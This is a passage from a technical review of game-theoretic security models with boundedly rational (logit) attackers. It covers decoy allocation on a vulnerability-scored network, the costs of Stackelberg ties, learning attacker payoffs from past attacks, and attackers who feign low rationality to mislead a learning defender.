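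The smaller network, from *Coordinated Multi-Domain Deception* (Sayed, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), has eight systems, each with a published vulnerability. Of the five ordinary computer systems, one has Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library; one has Ripple20, a family of flaws in the networking software of small connected devices; and one has Heartbleed, a flaw in an encryption library. The other two run Microsoft's SharePoint and Exchange. The three physical systems are an industrial controller, a VeraEdge sensor hub and an endoscope camera. The larger network adds copies of these systems, such as backup servers and paired gateways, for a total of 16 nodes.

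### Payoffs from vulnerability scores

The researchers base the payoffs on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 and separately scores how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it does. CVSS version 3 gives Log4Shell a severity of 10, an impact of 6 and an exploitability of 3.89, from which the researchers derive a 73% chance that an exploit works. The attacker's value for the system is then 0.73 × 10 − 0.27 × 3.89 = 6.25. The defender's value is −0.73 × 6 + 0.27 × 5 = −3.03, where 5 is the defender's reward for a failed attack. The researchers rescale the attacker's values to run from 1 to 10 and the defender's from −10 to −1.

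If an attack avoids the decoys, each side's payoff is ten times the value it places on the system. The table shows these payoffs under version 3, before costs.

| System | Attacker gains | Defender loses |
|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | 100 | 100 |
| Ripple20 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| Heartbleed | 61.3 | 64.8 |
| Exchange | 39.2 | 55.2 |
| Endoscope | 39.2 | 26.9 |
| VeraEdge | 39.0 | 26.6 |
| Controller | 25.6 | 10 |
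| SharePoint | 10 | 30.6 |

An attacker who hits a decoy loses five times the value they place on the system, and the defender gains the same amount. Each side also loses points for its own decoys or attacks, and the other side gains the same number of points. So the game departs from zero-sum only when an attack succeeds, because the two sides value the systems differently. Exchange and the endoscope are worth the same to the attacker, but the defender loses twice as much from a successful attack on Exchange as from one on the endoscope. Part of this difference comes from rescaling the two sets of values separately, and that part is not evidence of what real intruders want.

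The attacker's expected payoff from attacking system i is V_a(i)·(10 − 15·x_i) plus a term for costs, where x_i is the share of decoy effort spent on system i and V_a(i) is the attacker's rescaled value for it. The calculations in this section use decoy costs of 10 points for a computer system and 4 for a physical one, and attack costs of 2 and 8 respectively. These costs closely reproduce the published results for the 8-node game under version 3.

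### The defender's payoff as λ rises

Rahman and colleagues computed the defender's best payoff on the 8-node network for λ from 0.1 to 500. The payoff is −47.34 at λ = 0.1, falls to −51.19 at λ = 0.5, rises to −49.88 at λ = 2 and then approaches −48.94, the strong Stackelberg value. The defender therefore does worst against a moderately irrational attacker, and better against a very irrational one than against a perfectly rational one. Spreading the decoys evenly earns −87.00 against a perfectly rational attacker, and putting them all on Log4Shell earns −106.53.

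The strong Stackelberg coverage, which is optimal against a perfectly rational attacker, puts 39.4% of the defender's effort on Log4Shell, 38.5% on Ripple20 and 22.1% on Heartbleed. This makes the three equally attractive to the attacker. The next table gives results for a logit attacker facing this coverage.

| λ | Attacks on the three tied systems | Attacks on Exchange | Attacks on the other four | Payoff of the perfect-rationality defence | Best possible payoff |
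|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61% | 17% | 22% | −47.40 | −47.34 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 1% | −51.51 | −51.19 |
| 2 | 99% | 1% | 0% | −50.31 | −49.88 |
| Infinite | 100% | 0% | 0% | −50.18 | −48.94 |

At λ = 0.1 the attacker often hits the physical systems or SharePoint, and the defender loses between 12 and 39 points instead of about 50. By λ = 0.5 the attacker has nearly stopped making these less harmful mistakes, but still can't reliably distinguish Exchange from the best targets. Exchange has no decoys in this plan. Attacking it earns the attacker 1.75 points less than attacking Log4Shell, and the defender loses 63 points. The attacker avoids Exchange only at higher λ.

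By the earlier result, the slope of the curve is the covariance of the two sides' payoffs over the attacker's choices. Under this fixed coverage, the slope is about −43 at λ = 0.1, where the attacker is abandoning the systems the defender would like to see attacked. It passes through zero just below λ = 0.5 and is about +1 at λ = 1, where Exchange is the only mistake the attacker still makes often. The curve has therefore finished most of its fall by the smallest λ that would count as "low rationality" in the rest of the study.

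### Convergence to the strong Stackelberg value

V is the strong Stackelberg value, and V(λ) is the defender's best payoff against a logit attacker. V(λ) approaches V as λ grows, provided the defender can get payoffs as close to V as desired using commitments that leave the attacker a single best response.

The proof has to rule out a limit below V and a limit above it. For the first, choose a commitment within ε of V that leaves a single best response, and let η be the gap between the attacker's best target and the runner-up. The total chance of a mistake is at most (n − 1)·exp(−λη) with n targets, and a mistake costs the defender at most some fixed amount M. So

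V(λ) ≥ V − ε − M·(n − 1)·exp(−λη)

The last term vanishes as λ grows, and ε can be as small as we like.

The limit can't exceed V, whether or not the condition holds. At very large λ the attacker almost never picks a target worse than the best by any fixed margin, so in the limit attacks fall only on targets that tie for best under the limiting coverage. The defender's average payoff over those targets can't exceed the payoff at the one most favourable to the defender, and V is already calculated as if the attacker chooses that one.

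The condition holds on the 8-node network. Moving half a percentage point of decoy effort from Log4Shell to Ripple20 and Heartbleed makes Log4Shell one point more attractive than the other two and lowers the defender's payoff there by 0.73. As λ rises, a smaller gap is enough to steer the attacker, and by λ = 500 the best payoff is within 0.02 of V.

The condition can fail when a guard's schedule covers several targets together. *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games* (Guo, Gan and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with four targets and one guard, who protects either targets 1, 2 and 3 together or target 4 alone. If the guard follows the first schedule with probability p, the attacker's payoffs at targets 1, 2 and 3 are 1 − 2p, 2(1 − 2p) and 3(1 − 2p). Target 3 is the best of these when p is below 1/2, and target 1 is the best when p is above 1/2. Target 2 is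 never strictly best, but it ties with the other two at p = 1/2, where all three payoffs are zero.

An attack on target 2 pays the defender 100 points if the guard is there and nothing otherwise. The strong Stackelberg equilibrium sets p = 1/2, where the attacker is indifferent among three targets, and its value is 50 because it assumes an attack on target 2. The other two targets pay the defender zero on average. A logit attacker attacks all three equally often at p = 1/2, so the defender gets about 16.7 points at large λ. Moving p in either direction makes another target more attractive than target 2 and lowers target 2's share of the attacks, so V(λ) approaches 16.7 instead of 50.

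In random games with schedules like these, Guo and colleagues found that the strong Stackelberg value was higher than the defender could secure in 18% to 38% of cases, depending on the setting. They compare such games to port patrols, where one boat's route covers several targets. They propose choosing the best outcome for the defender among the targets that the defender can make strictly best for the attacker. In the example, the defender sets p = 9/14, the attacker chooses target 4, and the defender gets about 8.8 points. The defender would get more against a logit attacker at p = 1/2, but the 8.8 points don't depend on how the attacker breaks a tie.

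### What a tie costs

Although the values converge, the perfect-rationality defence on the 8-node network does worse than its computed value against a very sharp logit attacker. It earns −50.18 rather than −48.94 because of the three-way tie.

| System | Coverage | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell | 39.4% | 48.95 | −48.95 |
| Ripple20 | 38.5% | 48.95 | −49.93 |
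| Heartbleed | 22.1% | 48.95 | −51.67 |

The computed value assumes that the attacker chooses Log4Shell. A logit attacker attacks each system a third of the time at every λ, so the defender's average payoff is −50.18.

The best plan for λ = 2 changes each vulnerability's coverage by at most half a percentage point. It puts about 39.0% of the effort on Log4Shell, 38.5% on Ripple20 and 22.6% on Heartbleed. The attacker's expected payoff is then 0.6 points higher for Log4Shell than for Ripple20 and 1 point higher than for Heartbleed, so about 69% of the attacks go to Log4Shell. The defender's payoff rises from −50.31 to −49.88.

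Ties of this kind are normal when the defender randomises. More decoys at the system the defender wants attacked reduce the damage there, so the best plan adds them until some other system is equally attractive to the attacker. In *Pure or Unstable*, Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove a more general result. If we draw the defender's payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment either uses no randomisation or leaves the attacker a tied reply that is worse for the defender. In zero-sum games tied replies are equally good for the defender, which is why the tie in the two-target game did the defender no harm. The theorem doesn't apply directly to security games because their payoffs are patterned, with a successful attack on a given target doing the same damage wherever the guards were, but the mechanism is the same.

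Černý and colleagues had shown the same hazard in an example of a game with a series of decisions. Every commitment that plays one action with probability below 0.6 is optimal against a perfectly rational opponent, but those with a probability close to 0.6 are nearly the worst available against opponents with λ = 0.33 or 0.83.

*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria* (Gan, Han and colleagues, 2023) deals with ties without modelling noise. The attacker, as follower, may choose any option within a margin δ of its best, and the defender, as leader, plans for the choice that hurts it most. Under a mild condition, the defender's loss compared with the strong Stackelberg value is at most proportional to δ when δ is small. On the 8-node network, the defender loses at most 0.73 points for each point of δ by keeping Log4Shell ahead by that margin. A defender who doubts that ties will break in its favour could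 therefore protect against them here with fairly little loss and without estimating λ.

On the 16-node network under version 3, the perfect-rationality defence makes three Log4Shell machines and two Ripple20 gateways equally attractive to the attacker. Its computed value is −76.92, but an attack on a Ripple20 gateway gives the defender −78.2. If attacks are split evenly across the five machines, the defender gets about −77.43, and Rahman and colleagues' simulations gave between −77.41 and −77.45 at every λ they tried. The logit rule is weakest with copies like these, as the earlier example of two identical ferry terminals showed. An attacker who first chooses between Log4Shell and Ripple20, and then picks a machine, would lower the defender's payoff to about −77.56. Rahman and colleagues name the nested logit model as the next step.

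### Guessing λ wrong

The researchers then tested what happens when the defender plans for the wrong λ. On the 16-node network, they computed the best plan for each of six assumed values and ran each plan against attackers with each of six true values. The table shows how many more points each plan earned than the perfect-rationality defence, where payoffs were about −77.

| True λ | Assumed λ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
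|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The published grid almost certainly has the labels for assumed and true λ swapped. As printed, a defender facing an attacker with λ = 1 gains 0.27 by planning for λ = 10 and only 0.10 by planning for λ = 1, but the plan for λ = 1 is by definition the best one against that attacker. The paper's separate results for the λ = 2 plan also fit much better with the labels exchanged. Even then, at a true λ of 0.5, the plan for 0.5 does slightly worse than the plans for 1 and 2, probably because the search stopped at a local peak.

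Every entry is positive, as in the other three games (the 8-node network and both networks under version 2), so the quantal response plans win all 144 comparisons. The comparisons are not independent, because all four games use the same eight vulnerabilities and the perfect-rationality defence loses in each for the same reason, its tie. The advantage of 0.49 in the bottom right corner recovers almost all of the 0.53 points lost to the tie. An attacker with λ = 50 hardly makes mistakes, so the gain there comes from breaking the tie and has little to do with modelling noise.

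A defender who assumes a λ of 50 gains only 0.03 when the true λ is 1, because the plan leaves payoff gaps too small for such an attacker to notice. In the two-target game, a low guess could leave the defender worse off than the equalising defence, but that doesn't happen in this grid because the perfect-rationality defence is itself exposed. Rahman and colleagues recommend assuming a λ between 2 and 10.

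Under version 2 of the scoring system, ties hurt the defender much more. The two sides disagree more about which flaws matter. A successful Heartbleed attack gains the attacker 72 points and loses the defender 56, while a successful Exchange attack gains the attacker 78 and loses the defender 92. On the 8-node network, the perfect-rationality defence makes six systems equally attractive to the attacker. Its computed value is −52.1, which assumes an attack on Heartbleed, but the average over all six is about −67. On the 16-node network, the defence ties nine systems, and its computed value is −63.1 but its realised value is near −80. The plan for λ = 2 has a value of −65.5 against an attacker with that λ, roughly 14 points better.

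The size of the benefit therefore depends on how differently the defender values the tied systems. In these games, that difference depends on which version of a scoring formula the analyst used, even for the same machines and flaws.

### Attackers who do not follow the logit rule

All these tests assume that the attacker follows the logit rule with some λ. Rahman and colleagues also ran the plan for λ = 2, unchanged, against 18 simulated attackers, most of which follow other rules. The costs in this test were slightly different, and they give the perfect-rationality defence a computed value of −77.55 on the 16-node network.

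The quantal response plan won against 12 of the 18 attackers. When the attacker's errors followed a normal distribution instead of an extreme value distribution with the same standard deviation, the plan won by 0.19 points at λ = 2, close to its 0.16-point lead against the logit attacker. It also won against attackers who accept any target within half a point of the best. Its largest lead, 1.08 points, came against an attacker who always picks, among those targets, the one that hurts the defender most.

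The perfect-rationality defence won against four attackers, by 0.12 to 0.24 points. Three of them play a best response most of the time and otherwise choose at random, and the fourth plays a best response to decoys it assumes are spread evenly. All four concentrate on a single target, and the defence does well because its computed value assumes an attack on that target. An attacker with five equally good targets could just as well have chosen a Ripple20 gateway, so these wins reflect how the simulation breaks ties as much as how rational the attacker is. Against a uniformly random attacker and the least rational logit attacker, the results were practically draws.

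The study did not test MATCH, which limits how much the defender can lose from each possible attacker mistake and was designed for attackers like the one in the 1.08-point win. It compared the quantal response defence only with the perfect-rationality defence, an even spread of decoys and a plan that puts everything on the most valuable system. The results show that leaving an exact tie is a bad idea, but not whether quantal response is the best way to avoid one.

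A defender who doesn't trust any single λ can plan for several at once. Rahman and colleagues computed one plan that maximises the average payoff over the six values in the grid and another that maximises a smoothed version of the worst payoff. The two plans were almost identical, earning −77.37 at λ = 0.5 and −77.06 at λ = 50. The plan for λ = 2 earned −77.36 and −77.16, so planning for the whole range gains 0.10 points against the most rational attackers and loses 0.01 against the least rational.

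The plan built for the worst case does 0.01 worse in its worst case than the plan for λ = 2 does. Different runs of the solver differ by about that much, and smoothing the minimum could also explain the gap. Differences this small, including the 0.03 at the edge of the grid, should not count for much.

### What the percentages measure

The paper's main result is that quantal response improves the defender's realised payoff by 46% to 175% across 25 sets of parameters. But on the 16-node network with the standard parameters, the average payoff over four values of λ rises only from −77.44 to −77.25, an improvement of about 0.25%.

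The percentages come from separate calculations in which the researchers varied the reward for catching an attacker, the gain from escaping the decoys, the costs and two other settings. They rebuilt and renormalised the payoffs each time, then divided the improvement by the size of the perfect-rationality defence's payoff. Some settings bring payoffs close to zero, where a small gain is a large percentage. For example, if the reward for a capture is high enough, captures can offset most of the losses.

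That can't explain all of the percentages. When the researchers varied the costs from a quarter to four times their standard level, the gain stayed between 84% and 88%, including at the standard level. Even the version 2 game, with its much larger tie, gives a gain of only about 18% on the published payoffs. The percentages must come from payoffs on a different scale from those in the rest of the study, but it is unclear which scale.

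Percentage changes in payoff have no fixed meaning in a game like this because, as Gan and colleagues point out, adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs or rescaling them leaves the equilibrium unchanged. Adding 77 points to each of the defender's payoffs would turn −77.44 and −77.25 into −0.44 and −0.25, and a gain of a quarter of one percent into one of 43%, without changing anyone's choices. Differences in points are more meaningful. For an attacker with λ = 2, they are a fraction of a point under version 3 and about 14 points under version 2. Rahman and colleagues call the margins modest and emphasize how consistent they are.

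### Borrowed values of λ

The study takes its range for λ from laboratory games, where payoffs span 20 points. On the 8-node network they span 150, the difference in payoff between a successful attack on Log4Shell and one that hits a decoy. If people judge payoffs relative to their range, Yang and colleagues' estimate of 0.55 becomes 0.07 on this network, Nguyen and colleagues' 0.91 becomes 0.12, and even a laboratory λ of 2 becomes 0.27.

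All the values in the 6 × 6 grid are higher than that. The lowest, 0.5, would correspond to a λ of almost 4 in the laboratory game, and the recommended default of 5 would correspond to more than 37. An attacker with λ = 5 misjudges each system by about a quarter of a point in a game where payoffs differ by 150. The grid therefore compares the two defences only against attackers who are much more rational than anyone in the experiments.

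At λ = 0.1, the value on the published curve closest to the laboratory players, the best plan for the 8-node network under version 3 gives the defender a payoff of −47.34, compared with −47.40 for the defence that assumes a perfectly rational attacker. Modelling the attacker's noise therefore gains the defender only 0.06, and even without modelling it, the defender does better than against a perfectly rational attacker. Professional intruders may well choose more carefully than online workers, but nobody has fitted λ to their choices in this game.

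Errors in the payoffs are a better reason to avoid exact ties, because an analyst who builds payoffs from severity scores is unlikely to get them right to within a tenth of a point. Suppose the attacker's real value for Heartbleed is 6.23 instead of the 6.13 that the formula gives. Under the perfect-rationality defence, Heartbleed is then 0.67 points more attractive than Log4Shell, so a perfectly rational attacker strikes it and the defender loses 51.67 points instead of 48.95. The plan for λ = 2 had made Heartbleed a full point less attractive than Log4Shell. The error doesn't close that gap, so the attacker still strikes Log4Shell and the defender loses 49.56.

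## Defenders who learn from past attacks

A defender who doubts payoffs built from severity scores, like those in the network game, could try to infer the attacker's payoffs from past attacks. This works best when the attacker makes mistakes, because the mistakes show how much the less attractive targets are worth to the attacker. But an attacker who knows the defender is studying past attacks can make mistakes on purpose.

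### What mistakes reveal

A perfectly rational attacker strikes the best target, so an attack shows which target is best under the current coverage but not how far the others fall short. To learn more, the defender must change the coverage until the attacker switches. With two targets this is quick, since ten steps of binary search locate the switching point to within a thousandth. In larger games, the useful coverages may form a tiny region that is very hard to find. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) proves that for any learning method there is a game with only a few actions in which the defender keeps losing for about 2^(2L) rounds, where L is the number of bits in the attacker's payoffs. With 10-bit payoffs, that is about a million rounds.

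Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, showed that learning is much easier when the attacker follows the logit rule. In their model the defender has m possible postings and the attacker has n targets. The defender knows λ but not the attacker's payoffs. In each round the defender commits to a mix of postings and sees which target the attacker picks. Taking logarithms of the logit rule gives

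ln(q_i/q_j) = λ·(U_a(i) − U_a(j))

Each U_a is an average of unknown payoffs, with weights the defender chose, so every ratio of attack frequencies gives a linear equation in those payoffs. If the defender could see the exact attack probabilities, m linearly independent mixes would be enough to recover all the payoff differences, however many targets there are. The overall level of the payoffs stays unknown but doesn't affect the attacker's choices.

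Wu and colleagues give an example of why the defender should care about targets that a perfectly rational attacker would ignore. Attacking the first target always gives the attacker 0.9, and attacking the second always gives 1. A perfectly rational attacker always attacks the second, so the defender chooses posting A, which earns the defender 1.1 there, over posting B, which earns 0.9. If the attacker attacks the first target, however, posting A earns −99 and posting B earns 100. At λ = 7.6, a value Wu and colleagues take from earlier experiments, the attacker attacks the first target 32% of the time. Posting A then earns −30.8 on average, and posting B earns 32.5.

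In the two-target game, the defender can estimate the targets' values from past attacks. The targets are worth 6 and 3 points, but suppose the defender knows only that a caught attacker gets nothing and that λ = 0.5. With the guard always at target 1, about 82% of attacks fall on target 2. The natural logarithm of 82/18 is 1.52, and dividing by 0.5 gives a value of 3.03 for target 2. With the guard always at target 2, about 95% of attacks fall on target 1, and the same calculation gives 5.9 for target 1.

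### How many attacks it takes

After N attacks, the estimated payoff gap has a standard error of about 1/(λ·√(N·s·(1 − s))), where s is the share of attacks on the better target. The table shows how many attacks the defender needs to estimate target 2's value with a standard error of 0.3 points while the guard stays at target 1.

| λ | Attacks on target 2 | Attacks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.7% | 445,000 |
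| 0.1 | 57.4% | 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 300 |
| 0.8 | 91.7% | 230 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 99.99997% | 1.5 million |

An almost random attacker barely responds to payoffs, so the defender needs many observations to detect its slight preference. Learning is also slow against an almost perfect attacker, because mistakes are so rare that the defender must wait a very long time to see any. The defender learns fastest between these extremes, at λ ≈ 0.8 for this payoff gap.

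The general result has the same shape. Wu and colleagues prove that the number of attacks needed is of order

m·log(mn/δ) / (ρ·ε²)

to recover the payoffs with an average error of ε/λ and a probability of failure of at most δ. Here ρ is the smallest probability with which the attacker strikes any target during the learning. For a fixed error in the payoffs, ε has to shrink in proportion to λ, so the number of attacks grows as 1/(ρλ²). It explodes at low λ because of the λ², and at high λ because ρ falls exponentially. For a typical noisy attacker ρ is about 1/n, and the number grows only a little faster than m times n.

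Their simulations, with logit attackers and up to ten million attacks, are consistent with this. Errors fell more slowly at low λ and were more erratic at high λ. No park or port will ever record ten million attacks, but a defender in a security game needs far fewer, because the attacker's payoff at each target depends on only two unknown numbers. The simulated defender learned much faster after taking this into account.

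Wu and colleagues recommend a method that uses only fixed postings, because inferring payoffs from similar mixes can magnify small errors. The method works poorly against a highly rational attacker, who strikes the same target every time the guard stands in one place. They address this by blending a fixed posting with a random mix. In the two-target game with λ = 2, keeping the guard at target 1 only 70% of the time shrinks the attacker's payoff gap from 3 points to 0.3, and each attack then gives about 90 times as much information about the gap. The defender still needs two different coverages to estimate the two values separately.

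Learning also exposes the defender to losses, because a guard who stands at target 2 for a month leaves the more valuable target open. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose a method in which the defender favours actions with high Fisher information, a measure of how much one observation should reveal about an unknown number, but weighs this against the expected loss. They prove that the estimates converge to the true values, and that with quadratic costs the defender's strategy converges to the best commitment. In their simulations it converged sooner than the strategy of a defender who didn't explore.

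Both methods treat λ as known. Attack frequencies depend only on λ multiplied by the payoffs, so a defender who assumes λ = 0.5 when it is really 1 will recover values of 12 and 6 instead of 6 and 3. The predictions remain correct as long as the attacker's behaviour stays the same, but they fail if the attacker later becomes more or less rational.

### Imitating a lower λ

The studies of deception reverse the assumption. The defender knows the attacker's payoffs and fits λ to past attacks by maximum likelihood, as Yang and colleagues did in the laboratory. In the model of Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding the Imitation Security Game*, a perfectly rational attacker chooses a value of λ to imitate and then behaves exactly like a logit attacker with that λ, both while the defender is learning and afterwards. The attacker solves

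maximise U_a(x*(λ), λ) over λ

where x*(λ) is the defender's best coverage against that λ, and U_a(x, λ) is the average payoff of a logit attacker facing coverage x. Their example has two targets and one guard:

| Guard's position | Attack on target 1 | Attack on target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | Defender 10, attacker 1 | Defender −100, attacker 0 |
| Target 2 | Defender −20, attacker 10 | Defender 1, attacker −1 |

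Against an honest, perfectly rational attacker, the defender always guards target 1. The attacker still strikes there and earns 1 point, while the defender gets 10. If the attacker strikes at random instead, the defender moves the guard to target 2 to avoid a loss of 100. The attacker then earns 4.5 on average and the defender −9.5.

Other imitated values give the following results.

| Imitated λ | Time the guard spends at target 1 | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
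|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.5 | −9.5 |
| 0.095 | 0% | 7.1 | −14.5 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 5.6 | −14.0 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 4.2 | −6.4 |
| Infinite (honest) | 100% | 1 | 10 |

The attacker's best disguise is the highest λ that still leaves target 1 unguarded, which is just under 0.1. This earns more than complete randomness because a higher λ earns the attacker more against a fixed defence. Even so, about a quarter of the attacks go to target 2 and lose a point each. Without them, the attacker would earn 10 instead of 7.1.

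In a zero-sum game, an attacker never gains from this kind of imitation, because when the defender knows an attacker's λ, the attacker's payoff never falls as λ rises.

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues simulated games with up to 100 targets whose payoffs ranged from uncorrelated to nearly zero-sum. The deceptive attacker gained and the defender lost in every setting, but the attacker's gain shrank as the games came closer to zero-sum. The best λ to imitate was low when payoffs were uncorrelated and rose as they became more opposed. In similar simulations, *A Complete Analysis on the Risk of Using Quantal Response* (Nguyen and Yadav, 2022) found that the attacker gained 61%. When the attacker couldn't be sure which λ the defender would fit, for example because rangers find only some of the snares, the attacker's payoff fell by only about 4%.

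### One pretender among many

Rangers usually can't tell whose snares they have found, so they fit one λ to all attackers. In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021) model a population in which one perfectly rational attacker controls a fixed share of the attacks and the others choose targets honestly with some λ. The rational attacker distorts the records while the defender is learning, then stops deceiving and attacks the best target.

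Because the fit matches the average payoff of the recorded attacks, an attacker lowers the estimate of λ most by always striking the target worth least to it. Suppose the defender in the earlier two-target game splits the guard's time evenly while learning, so the targets are worth 3 and 1.5 points to the attacker, and the honest attackers have λ = 1. A pretender who makes a quarter of all attacks can push the fitted λ anywhere between 0.31 and 1.23, and one who makes 39% can push it to zero.

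The attacker loses 1.5 points on each false attack, the difference between the two targets. A defender who believes that λ is 0.31 keeps the guard at target 1 about 79% of the time, and the rational attacker then earns 2.37 points at target 2. If the attacker had been honest, the defender would have estimated λ at 1.23 and the attacker would have earned 2.09. The deception benefits the attacker if it makes at least five or six later attacks for every false one. Deception can thus help an attacker even in a zero-sum game like this one, when the attacker is free to stop pretending.

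Nguyen, Sinha and He leave out this cost and count only what the attacker earns after the learning phase. In their simulations, which average over more than 3,000 games for each setting, the rational attacker drove the fitted λ to very low values, which greatly raised the attacker's payoff and greatly lowered the defender's. The effect was largest when the honest attackers chose targets nearly at random or when the rational attacker controlled many of the attacks. The attacker's gains are best read as an upper bound, because an attacker who also values profits from the learning phase would distort the records less.

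### Defences that expect pretence

An attacker can also lie about its preferences rather than λ. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, found that such lies normally lead the defender to the maximin strategy, which requires no knowledge of the attacker. They propose that the defender commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a strategy to each thing the defender might learn.

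Nguyen, Vu and colleagues apply the same idea to λ. Their rule assigns a defence that is reasonably good for both sides to the value the defender wants the attacker to show, and the defence that hurts the attacker most to every other value. In their simulations, the attacker imitated a λ close to 10, the highest value allowed. Nguyen and Yadav proved that a rule needs only two strategies, one for fitted values below a threshold and a harsh one for values above it. If the attacker can imitate any λ, this rule guarantees the defender at least the strong Stackelberg value.

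In the example with the 100-point loss, the best rule is to guard target 1 whatever the records look like. The attacker then has no reason to pretend, and the defender gets 10. But if the attacker really chooses at random, the defender gets −45 instead of −9.5. The rule is better than trusting the records only if the defender thinks there is at least a 59% chance that the attacker is perfectly rational. The attacker also has to know the rule and believe that the defender will stick to it even after months of apparently random attacks.

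Butler, Nguyen and Sinha (2021), in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, try to undo the distortion instead. They prove that if the pretender always tells the most profitable lie, the fitted λ never falls when the honest attackers' true λ rises. Each fitted value is therefore consistent with an interval of true values, and the defender can find the ends of that interval by trying candidate values and computing the pretender's best lie for each. With few attacks on record, the defender repeats the search for many simulated random draws and takes an interval wide enough to contain all the results. The defender then chooses the coverage with the best payoff under the worst λ in the interval, counting the rational attacker's share of attacks.

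Suppose again that the pretender controls a quarter of the attacks in the two-target game and always pushes the estimate as low as possible. A fitted λ of 0.31 then means that the true λ is 1. A fitted λ of 0 could come from any true λ between 0 and 0.46, because the pretender can make the records look random throughout that range. The game is zero-sum, so the defender should plan for 0.46.

In simulations, this method raised the defender's payoff considerably, and the pretender earned less the more attacks it controlled. The second result depends on the defender knowing exactly what share of the attacks the pretender controls. The method also assumes that the pretender expects a naive defender. Butler and colleagues defend this assumption by citing experiments in which people rarely reason more than a few steps ahead, but an attacker who knew about the method would deceive the defender differently.

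### Changing λ between rounds

An attacker who can vary λ over time gains even more, and can do so in zero-sum games. Suppose the defender in the two-target game refits λ after every round using only that round's attacks, and never assumes a λ above 10. When the defender believes the attacker is random, the guard stays at target 1, so the attacker strikes target 2 every time and earns 3 points. The defender then assumes λ = 10 and guards target 1 about 67% of the time, which makes the targets worth 1.98 and 2.01 points to the attacker. The attacker now splits the attacks evenly, which loses less than 0.02 points, and the defender again concludes that the attacker is random.

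The attacker averages about 2.5 points over the two rounds, compared with 2 for an honest, perfectly rational attacker. The defender can prevent most of this gain by fitting one λ to both rounds. The pooled estimate is about 2.7, because the even split between two nearly equal targets is only weak evidence about λ and the attacks in the other round are strong evidence of a highly rational attacker. Even a perfectly rational attacker can earn only 2.04 points against a defence built for that estimate.

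Pooling data from past attacks works less well when attackers change their behaviour without trying to deceive the defender, as when poachers return to places where they have succeeded. A defender who gives old attacks less weight adapts faster but is easier to fool.

### When to believe a noisy record

Recent theory is divided on whether a defender can learn anything useful from a fully strategic opponent. When a seller repeatedly faces the same patient buyer, adjusting the price to the buyer's past decisions earns no more than the best fixed price, because the buyer will refuse good offers to get better ones later. *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) argues that pricing is an exception. In games with randomly drawn payoffs, the probability that a leader can profit from learning approaches 1 as the number of possible follower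 types grows. This result concerns average payoffs and requires the leader to commit to the whole policy in advance. The paper contrasts it with earlier work on leaders who care about the worst case, for whom learning generally doesn't help.

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how much a follower can harm a leader by lying a limited amount. The follower has a budget for its total squared deviation from honest best responses over T rounds. Under the best learning rule, the leader's total loss compared with full information grows like log T if the budget is small, and in proportion to the budget if it is larger. No learning rule can avoid this loss, because a leader who accurately tells similar followers apart gives one of them a reason to imitate another. Some lying can help the leader by offsetting a bias in the leader's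 own estimates. Because the model has continuous actions and no logit rule, it supports only the general lesson for security games that the harm depends on how much the attacker can lie.

By that standard, the laboratory estimates of λ are fairly safe, since the players had no motive to deceive. Poachers' records are probably safe too if there are many poachers. A pretender with a tenth of the attacks in the two-target example, instead of a quarter, would need about 24 later attacks to make up for each false one, and every other skilled poacher would share the benefit. A network intruder is a more plausible pretender, because automated probes take little effort and one intruder may produce most of the records. All the evidence that imitation benefits attackers comes from calculations and simulations, and none of these studies observed a real attacker doing it.

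How far the defender can trust attack records also depends on the coverage in force when they were made. An attacker pretending to be less rational gives up a lot of payoff by repeatedly attacking a clearly worse target, but almost none by attacking at random among nearly equal targets. A defence designed for a highly rational attacker leaves targets nearly equal, so records made under it are the least trustworthy.

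In these games the attacker nearly always gains by looking less rational than they are, so a high fitted λ is more believable than a low one. A cautious defender can treat the fitted value as a lower bound on the attacker's true λ. If the fitted λ in the two-target game is 0.31, planning for 1 instead raises the defender's expected loss by 0.04 points if the attacker's λ really is 0.31, and lowers it by 0.26 points if the attacker is perfectly rational and only pretending to be noisy.
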